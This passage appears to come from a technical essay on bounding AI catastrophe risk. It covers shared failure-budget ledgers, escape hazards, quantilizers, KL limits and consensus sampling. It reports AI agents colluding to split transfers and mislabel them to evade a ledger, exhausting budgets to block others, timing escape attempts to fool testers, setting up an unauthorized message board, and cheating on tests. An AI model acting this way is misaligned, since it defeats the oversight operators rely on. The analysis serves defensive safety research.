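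√(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½ × Σε²

stays within the limit, where the sums include the next analysis. With a limit of 10 and δ at one in a million, this allows 270 analyses at ε = 0.1, whereas simple addition allows 100. So the analyst gets nearly all the benefit of advanced composition without planning every step in advance.

### Why catastrophes get no square-root saving

A hundred independent actions, each with a 10⁻⁶ risk of catastrophe, have a total risk of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or 0.99995 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost exactly the sum of the individual risks. A square-root rule would give only about 10⁻⁵. In general, n independent actions with risk p each have a total risk of at least np − n(n − 1)p²/2, where the second term is negligible when np is small.

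An action that goes well does not undo a catastrophe, whereas an analysis with a negative privacy loss offsets an earlier positive one. The total probability of catastrophe could be much lower than the sum of the bounds if failures tended to happen together. But an optimizer seeking a catastrophe has no reason to arrange this, and it can make a catastrophe more likely within the same budget by reducing the overlap between failures.

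Both composition rules for differential privacy add up the δ terms in full, as kδ, and the square-root saving applies only to ε. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter also keeps a separate running sum of δ, which covers rare events where the loss of privacy may have no limit. A charge against a failure budget is like δ, so the operator can use the idea of a filter, but without the square-root saving.

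### One ledger for many agents

If several AI agents can each cause harm, limiting each one separately does not control the total harm. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) shows this with a simulated company that has fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates up to $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses.

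On an ordinary day, the agents buy independently and stay within the tolerance. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying attractive to all of them at once. If the company has to reverse a purchase, it can recover 75 percent of the value on average, so the expected loss is 25 cents per dollar. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compare the separate limits with a shared ledger that charges 52 cents per dollar, a level the actual loss should exceed only 5 percent of the time. The ledger blocks any purchase that would take total charges above $250,000.

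With only the separate limits, the agents exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, and losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, although every purchase was within its agent's own cap. With the shared ledger, they never exceeded it, and losses settled at about 0.48 times the tolerance, the ratio of the average loss to the charge. With a thousand agents and the same tolerance, losses reached 48 times the tolerance under the separate limits but stayed at 0.48 times under the ledger.

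In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap. The full amount passed the separate limits, but the shared ledger allowed only $459,000, however small the orders, because it charges by the amount transferred and not by the number of orders. At 52 cents per dollar, the charges come to about $239,000, which is nearly the ledger's limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected them immediately, and at 2.2 times when detection lagged by fifty time steps. This approach cannot protect against a catastrophe, because the first loss it detects could be the catastrophe.

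The shared ledger's perfect record is not strong evidence about real agents, because the simulated agents proposed purchases at random and the researchers set the charges using the true distribution of losses. But some evidence suggests that real agents respond to shared triggers. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of them took the same kind of external action in response.

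### Bounded charges and bounded losses

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish between a limit on charges and a limit on losses. The ledger can guarantee the first as long as its software works, which includes identifying each agent correctly and keeping all copies of the total consistent. The second also requires the charges to be right. When the researchers made them wrong, losses often exceeded the tolerance:

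| Error in the charges | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents label final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |

The ledger showed a total within the limit in all of these cases. When recovery falls to 25 percent, for example, the company loses an average of 75 cents per dollar while the ledger still charges 52. If the agents spent the whole limit under those conditions, the expected loss would be about $361,000. Raising the charges in response works only if the operator notices almost at once. In a burst of purchases that lasted fifty time steps, a delay of five steps still left 39 percent of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

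Charges that are too high also cause problems, but the operator can see them. At four times the correct charge, the agents could carry out only 5 percent, by value, of the purchases they proposed. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side. To prevent false labels, software outside the agent's control classifies each action using evidence such as the tool and the type of request. If it can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge among the classes that might fit.

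An estimate that is right on average does not satisfy the ledger's first rule. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation where agents took twenty actions each and a controller decided which ones needed extra checks. Even after they adjusted the controller's estimated failure probabilities to match observed failure rates, the true expected harm exceeded the charge for 54 percent of the actions that went ahead unchecked. The total harm from those actions exceeded the budget by 10 percent in one setting and by 2 percent in another. The simulation generated these actions at random, so the errors partly averaged out. An optimizer that could recognize actions whose charges were too low would choose them, and the excess could be much larger.

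About half the harm in that simulation came from actions that had passed through a check. The ledger counted no risk against the budget for these actions, although the checks were imperfect. A ledger for a failure budget has to count the risk that remains after a check.

### Refused work and exhausted budgets

The shared ledger in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation let all routine purchases through until the price alert. It then admitted only 14 percent of the purchases the alert triggered. Some of the purchases it refused would have benefited the company. Once the budget was used up, the ledger also blocked routine purchases until the next period. Doubling the budget let more purchases through, but losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33 percent of runs.

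A budget can also lead a controller to check the wrong actions. When Zhang and colleagues added one to their controller and held total computation constant, the share of runs with a serious harmful effect rose from 7.02 to 11.82 percent. Once the ledger was full, the controller had to check every later action, including ones with little risk, so it had less computing time for dangerous ones. The ledger result still holds, because it guarantees only that the total stays within the budget if the charges are high enough. But adding a ledger with inaccurate charges can make a system less safe than devoting the same effort to the riskiest actions.

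A shared budget also lets one system stop the others. An agent that cannot steal everything it wants can still use up the budget, or reserve it for actions it never carries out, and the gate will then refuse everybody else. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, a rogue group of agents left an innocent group able to carry out only 48 percent of its proposals. Limiting the rogue group to 60 percent of the total budget raised that to 89 percent. In a separate test, colluding agents could move $459,000, but only $200,000 when each agent was limited to 5 percent of the budget. These smaller limits bring back some of the rigidity of fixed shares, because an agent may reach its own limit while the company still has budget left.

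The other remedy is to let a person approve exceptions. Allowing up to fifty of them per period restored 93 percent of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of possible losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's scheme records these losses in a separate account instead of counting them against the ordinary budget. A failure budget has to count exceptions, since an approved action can still cause a catastrophe. The operator would have to set part of the budget aside for them in advance. Otherwise, a system could exhaust the budget to pressure people to approve more exceptions.

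Renewing the budget has a similar effect. When the ledger in the simulation reset at the start of each period, 72 percent of an attack spread over three periods got through. An operator who accepts a 3 × 10⁻⁴ probability of catastrophe each year accepts a probability of up to about 3 × 10⁻³ over ten years.

### Hazards that depend on the budget

A gate's refusal can change what a system does next. Chen had three language models propose changes to a live database through the same gate. At a low budget, the gate prevented losses from all three, but the models differed in how many more actions they proposed after their first refusal. Operators therefore cannot assume that a system measured under one budget will behave the same way under another.

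Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a model of how this matters. On each attempt at a task, an agent may complete it within the rules, stop safely, or escape, which means causing an effect outside its approved scope. Otherwise it tries again until it runs out of attempts. The hazard of each outcome is its probability on the current attempt, given that the run has not yet ended. Let e be the hazard of escape and h the combined hazard of all the outcomes that end a run. If neither changes, the probability of escape within K attempts is

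F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

An agent that often finishes or stops has fewer chances to escape. Suppose e is 10⁻⁴, the same as channel A's leak rate, and the failure budget is 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the agent never finishes or stops, three attempts fit the budget. If it finishes or stops on 30 percent of attempts, six attempts fit. At 35 percent, the probability of escape never exceeds about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, however many attempts the operator allows.

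These larger limits are only nominal bounds, because an optimizer can decide not to stop. Bouke also splits the hazard of escape into the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and the leak rate, which is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. A uniform bound has to assume that the agent tries every time and never stops, which brings the limit back to three attempts.

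The formula also fails if the hazards depend on how many attempts remain. For example, a system might try to escape only on its last permitted attempt, and succeed with probability 10⁻³. Testers allow ten attempts per run, see one escape per thousand runs, and calculate an average hazard of 10⁻⁴ per attempt. The operator then allows three attempts, expecting a total risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴. But the system still tries to escape on the last one, so the risk is still 10⁻³, more than three times the budget.

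Testers could look for this by varying the number of attempts and whether the system knows that number. Published evaluations rarely allow this comparison. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 90 do not state whether the agent knows its budget. In 79, the results do not distinguish running out of attempts from failing for other reasons.

Hazards can also depend on whether the system can do what people ask of it. Bouke uses figures from OpenAI's report on an evaluation in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks and does not give the hazard on each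 attempt, but it is consistent with agents being more likely to leave their approved scope when they cannot succeed within it.

If so, giving agents an easy way to stop should help. Bouke cites a result from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the written instructions. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could flag such a task for human review. The figures do not show whether the model stopped more often or changed its approach in some other way. The mechanism for stopping also has to work. In one incident Bouke reviewed, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

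With several agents, the total depends on how their failures are related. If each of fifty agents has an escape probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one escapes can be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁴, if they always escape together, to 1.5 percent, if no two ever escape together. Letting agents share what they learn may also change the hazards, so Bouke warns against treating fifty agents with ten attempts each as one agent with five hundred attempts.

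A ledger still works when hazards change with the budget, as long as the amount deducted for each attempt covers the worst the system could do with any number of attempts left. For the system that waits until its last attempt, any attempt might be the last, so every deduction would have to be 10⁻³ and the gate would block every attempt. An operator who needs more work from the system has to reduce the leak rates further or limit how far its behaviour can differ from what testers have observed.

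## Limiting how far the system can depart from safe behaviour

Bounds measured under one pattern of behaviour, called the reference behaviour, are only nominal, but they can still limit an optimizer that stays close to that pattern. If no outcome becomes more than M times as likely as it is under the reference behaviour, no channel's failure probability can grow more than M-fold. M is called the amplification factor.

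For the proof, let an outcome x be everything that happens over the period. Let Q(x) be its probability under the reference and P(x) its probability under the optimizer.

1. The limit requires P(x) ≤ M × Q(x) for every outcome x.
2. Channel k fails in some set of outcomes. Adding up the inequality over that set shows that the channel's failure probability is at most M times its value under the reference.
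3. The same sum over every outcome in which any channel fails shows that the total also grows at most M-fold.

The proof works for any set of outcomes, so it covers channels nobody has listed, as long as the reference rarely fails through them.

In the running example, the reference is the original pattern of demands, which has a total failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. If M is 100, the total could reach 2.8 × 10⁻², about 93 times the failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. To guarantee that the total stays within budget at this M, the operator would need a reference about a hundred times safer, with a total of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. With the present reference, M could be no more than 1.07, which leaves almost no room to optimize.

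A factor of 100 doesn't stop the optimizer from steering, because channel C receives 1 percent of demands under the reference and could now receive all of them. It does help against an optimizer that knows which inputs trigger a design fault, which would succeed at most 2.8 percent of the time instead of every time. A factor of 10 would restrict steering too. C could then receive at most 10 percent of demands and B at most 90 percent, so steering alone could raise the total to 1.9 × 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻² without a limit.

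### Best-of-n and quantilizers

One way to enforce such a limit is best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates from the reference and keeping the one with the highest score. The chosen candidate can be a failure only if at least one of the n is, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most n times the reference's failure probability.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two candidates have the same score. Let F be the probability that one reference sample scores no higher than candidate y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability

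Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

This equals y's probability under the reference, F − F⁻, multiplied by a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so the amplification factor is at most n. In the running example, best-of-100 would fail with probability 1 − (1 − 2.8 × 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 2.76 × 10⁻², if failures always had the highest scores, and would almost never fail if they always had the lowest.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another method, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing a random action from the top fraction of a reference distribution. That distribution could be, for example, the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

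1. Rank the actions by how well they serve the system's objective.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference probability.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the kept actions sum to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If an action's effects don't depend on who chose it, no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely either. With q = 0.01, this limit, M, is 100. No other method with the same limit on each action achieves a higher expected score, because a quantilizer gives the best actions all the probability that the limit allows.

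The table compares the two methods by win rate, the probability that the chosen action scores higher than a single sample from the reference. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. For a quantilizer, it is 1 − q/2 if there are no ties.

| Amplification factor | Highest total in the example | Reference total needed for the budget | Best-of-n win rate | Quantilizer win rate |
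|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 90.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.8 × 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Raising the factor from 10 to 100 adds less than ten percentage points to either win rate and requires a reference ten times safer. A small factor may be enough for ordinary tasks, but hard tasks may need a larger one because the limit applies to successes as well as failures. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a factor of 100 can raise the success rate to at most 10 percent.

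### An average limit and rare events

Developers who train language models with a reward usually restrict a different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

This is the average logarithm of the amplification over the outcomes that the trained system produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Because it is an average, one outcome can have a very large amplification if it remains fairly uncommon.

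Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference and the trained system may diverge by one nat.

1. Let α be the catastrophe's new probability. The cheapest way to reach it is to multiply every catastrophic outcome by α / 10⁻⁹ and every other outcome by (1 − α) / (1 − 10⁻⁹).
2. The divergence is then α × ln(α / 10⁻⁹) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) / (1 − 10⁻⁹)).
3. For α = 0.059, the two terms are about 1.056 and −0.057, which sum to almost exactly 1.

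One nat therefore allows the probability to rise to about 6 percent, which is 59 million times its original value. In the running example, the probability could rise from 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ to about 18 percent.

Stronger limits are possible. The next table compares three limits that a quantilizer with q = 1/e would just meet, where e is about 2.72. The averages are again over the outcomes the trained system produces.

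| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest probability of a 10⁻⁹ event |
|---|---|---|
| Average logarithm of the amplification (KL divergence) | 1 | 5.9% |
| Average amplification | e | 0.004% |
| Largest amplification | e | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

A KL limit of one nat is too loose to keep an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference within the failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The limit would have to be about 0.0035 nats. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates the protection a one-nat limit gives when it says that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. But the paper is right that some other measures are worse. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets the probability of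 a catastrophe rise to 1 percent even if the reference would never cause it, whereas any finite KL limit would keep that probability at zero.

The same divergence can also carry very different risks, so an operator who knows only the divergence can't tell how large the risk is. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n diverges by at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 100, this limit is 3.6 nats, and best-of-n raises the probability of a 10⁻⁹ event to at most 10⁻⁷. A system restricted only by a 3.6-nat limit on divergence could raise that probability to about 20 percent.

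### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors in an optimizer's score partly determine whether it has a reason to concentrate on rare outcomes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

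With heavy-tailed errors, a system can provably achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, while its true value is no better than the reference's. It can do this by producing errors larger than t with probability c/t, for some constant c. These errors add at least about c to the average score. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more often the errors occur than under the reference, which shrinks to zero as t grows because the distribution is heavy-tailed.

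For example, suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, and c is 10. With t = 10,000, the system produces errors above t once in 1,000 outcomes and diverges from the reference by about 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outcomes and diverges by about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, its average score rises by at least 10. Limiting the largest amplification to M would prevent this, because the average error size could then grow at most M-fold.

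The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing of value, which need not involve any harm. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, then the true value can rise without limit as the developers relax the KL penalty.

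Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A language model that used the highest-scoring input 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Light tails are also not enough for safety, since other researchers had already seen true quality fall as a language model's score rose. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and true value are not independent in practice.

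Later systems may have heavier-tailed rewards than the two models Kwa and colleagues tested. They give the example of a trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid enormous losses. A KL limit would also permit the same worst case even with a light-tailed reward, because the one-nat calculation does not depend on the score.

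### An unsafe or uncertain reference

The protection from any limit of this kind depends on how rarely the reference fails. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a reference fails with probability at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 10,000 runs without a failure, and showing the same for 3 × 10⁻⁶ takes about a million. Each run has to represent the whole period. Testers do not have to anticipate what an optimizer would do, which is a large advantage over searching for its worst behaviour, but the reference must behave the same way in tests as in use.

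A human reference is usually an imitation, because nobody knows the exact probability of everything a person might do. Cohen and colleagues point out that a system can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people it imitates. For example, the imitation may give a probability of 10⁻⁴ to an action those people would never take, because it had too little data to rule the action out. Even if the system can multiply the probability of any action by at most M = 100, an optimizer can then take this action 1 percent of the time.

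They show that this problem is severe for an idealized imitator that considers every computable pattern and favours simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, such an imitator cannot rule out that people will suddenly start acting in a simple new way. Maximizing a reward can be simple to describe, so the imitator gives it some probability. An optimizer can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue near-maximal reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays modest. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

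The result is more worrying for loose limits than for tight ones. If the imitator gives the harmful plan a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, a KL limit of 14 nats lets the optimizer follow the plan every time. An amplification factor of 100 lets it follow the plan with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, which is a third of the failure budget.

Cohen and colleagues also trained an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with a KL penalty and found that it exploited the fact that the original model seldom rules out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the exact failure in their theory. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which has better theoretical guarantees but cannot feasibly be computed exactly.

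Ordinary behaviour in the reference can also be dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the reference. That would be true of a reference based on office workers, but it is much less reassuring for a system that imitates software engineers, who write optimizing programs all the time.

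### What quantilizers achieved in games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three computer games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring recorded human games.

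In all three games, the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than a system trained to maximize the score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than a system that imitated all the human players in a game with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games.

Pinball was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Under this guarantee, if the score overstates the true value by k on average in the human games, an exact quantilizer's score overstates it by at most k/q on average. The guarantee requires that the score never understate the true value by more than a known amount. Carey's networks only approximated a quantilizer, so even in pinball they could have multiplied the average overstatement by more than 1/q. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment on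 the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Enforcing the limit on each output

For a language model, an operator can enforce the limit without relying on training. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole output. Suppose the optimizer produces output y with probability P(y), and a gate releases it with probability M × Q(y) / P(y), or always if that ratio is above 1. The output then gets through with probability at most M × Q(y), regardless of how the optimizer chooses its outputs. The operator has to run the optimizer to be sure that P(y) is correct.

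However, the gate may reject nearly every output. If each of 1,000 tokens is only 5 percent less likely under the reference than under the optimizer, the whole output is about 2 × 10²² times less likely under the reference. With M = 100, the gate would almost never release it.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a related method that needs no single trusted reference. The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which.

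1. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times. After that it abstains, meaning it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and each give a harmful output a probability of one in a million, while the third gives it 1 percent. When that output comes up, the algorithm accepts it about 0.03 percent of the time. In each round, the probability of returning it is exactly one in a million, the average of the models' two lowest probabilities.

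Over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", so the operator doesn't have to recognize unsafe outputs. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with harms that inspection can't detect, such as a card number hidden in an image. With R = 10, the s safest models would need an average risk of at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ to stay within a budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for one answer.

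The algorithm abstains more often when the models agree less. With R = 10, it abstains 2.8 percent of the time if each round has a 30 percent chance of acceptance, and about 60 percent of the time if that chance is 5 percent. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, because even harmless language models may agree very little on exact outputs. They also expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but some jailbreaks already work on many models.

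A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes recording acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and using them to exclude models that seem unsafe for a particular task. It claims to prove that the operator can control the risk threshold. Exclusion should help most against models that disagree with the rest often enough to stand out.

### Limits over many decisions

A limit applied separately to each decision can fail badly when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose a system chooses thirty yes-or-no settings, the reference picks each one at random, and one combination is catastrophic. The reference produces that combination about once in a billion attempts. An amplification factor of 2 per setting lets the optimizer choose every setting freely, so it can produce the catastrophic combination every time.

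Information can leak in the same way. Kalai and colleagues show that one answer from their algorithm can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information. When R = 10, the limit is about 3.5 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so an unsafe model might reveal one in as few as 16 answers.

A limit on the whole sequence prevents this but leaves the optimizer few choices. If M is 100 for all thirty settings together, the catastrophic combination has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁷. The optimizer can then choose only six settings freely, because six use a factor of 64 and a seventh would need 128. The same limit over a year of work would make the system almost indistinguishable from its reference.

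An operator can allow more if it charges each decision to a ledger at M times the reference's risk in the current situation. In the example, once the other twenty-nine settings were in place, the last one would be charged 1, because the reference would complete the combination half the time. The operator therefore needs to know the reference's risk in every situation the optimizer could bring about, including ones the reference would almost never reach by itself.
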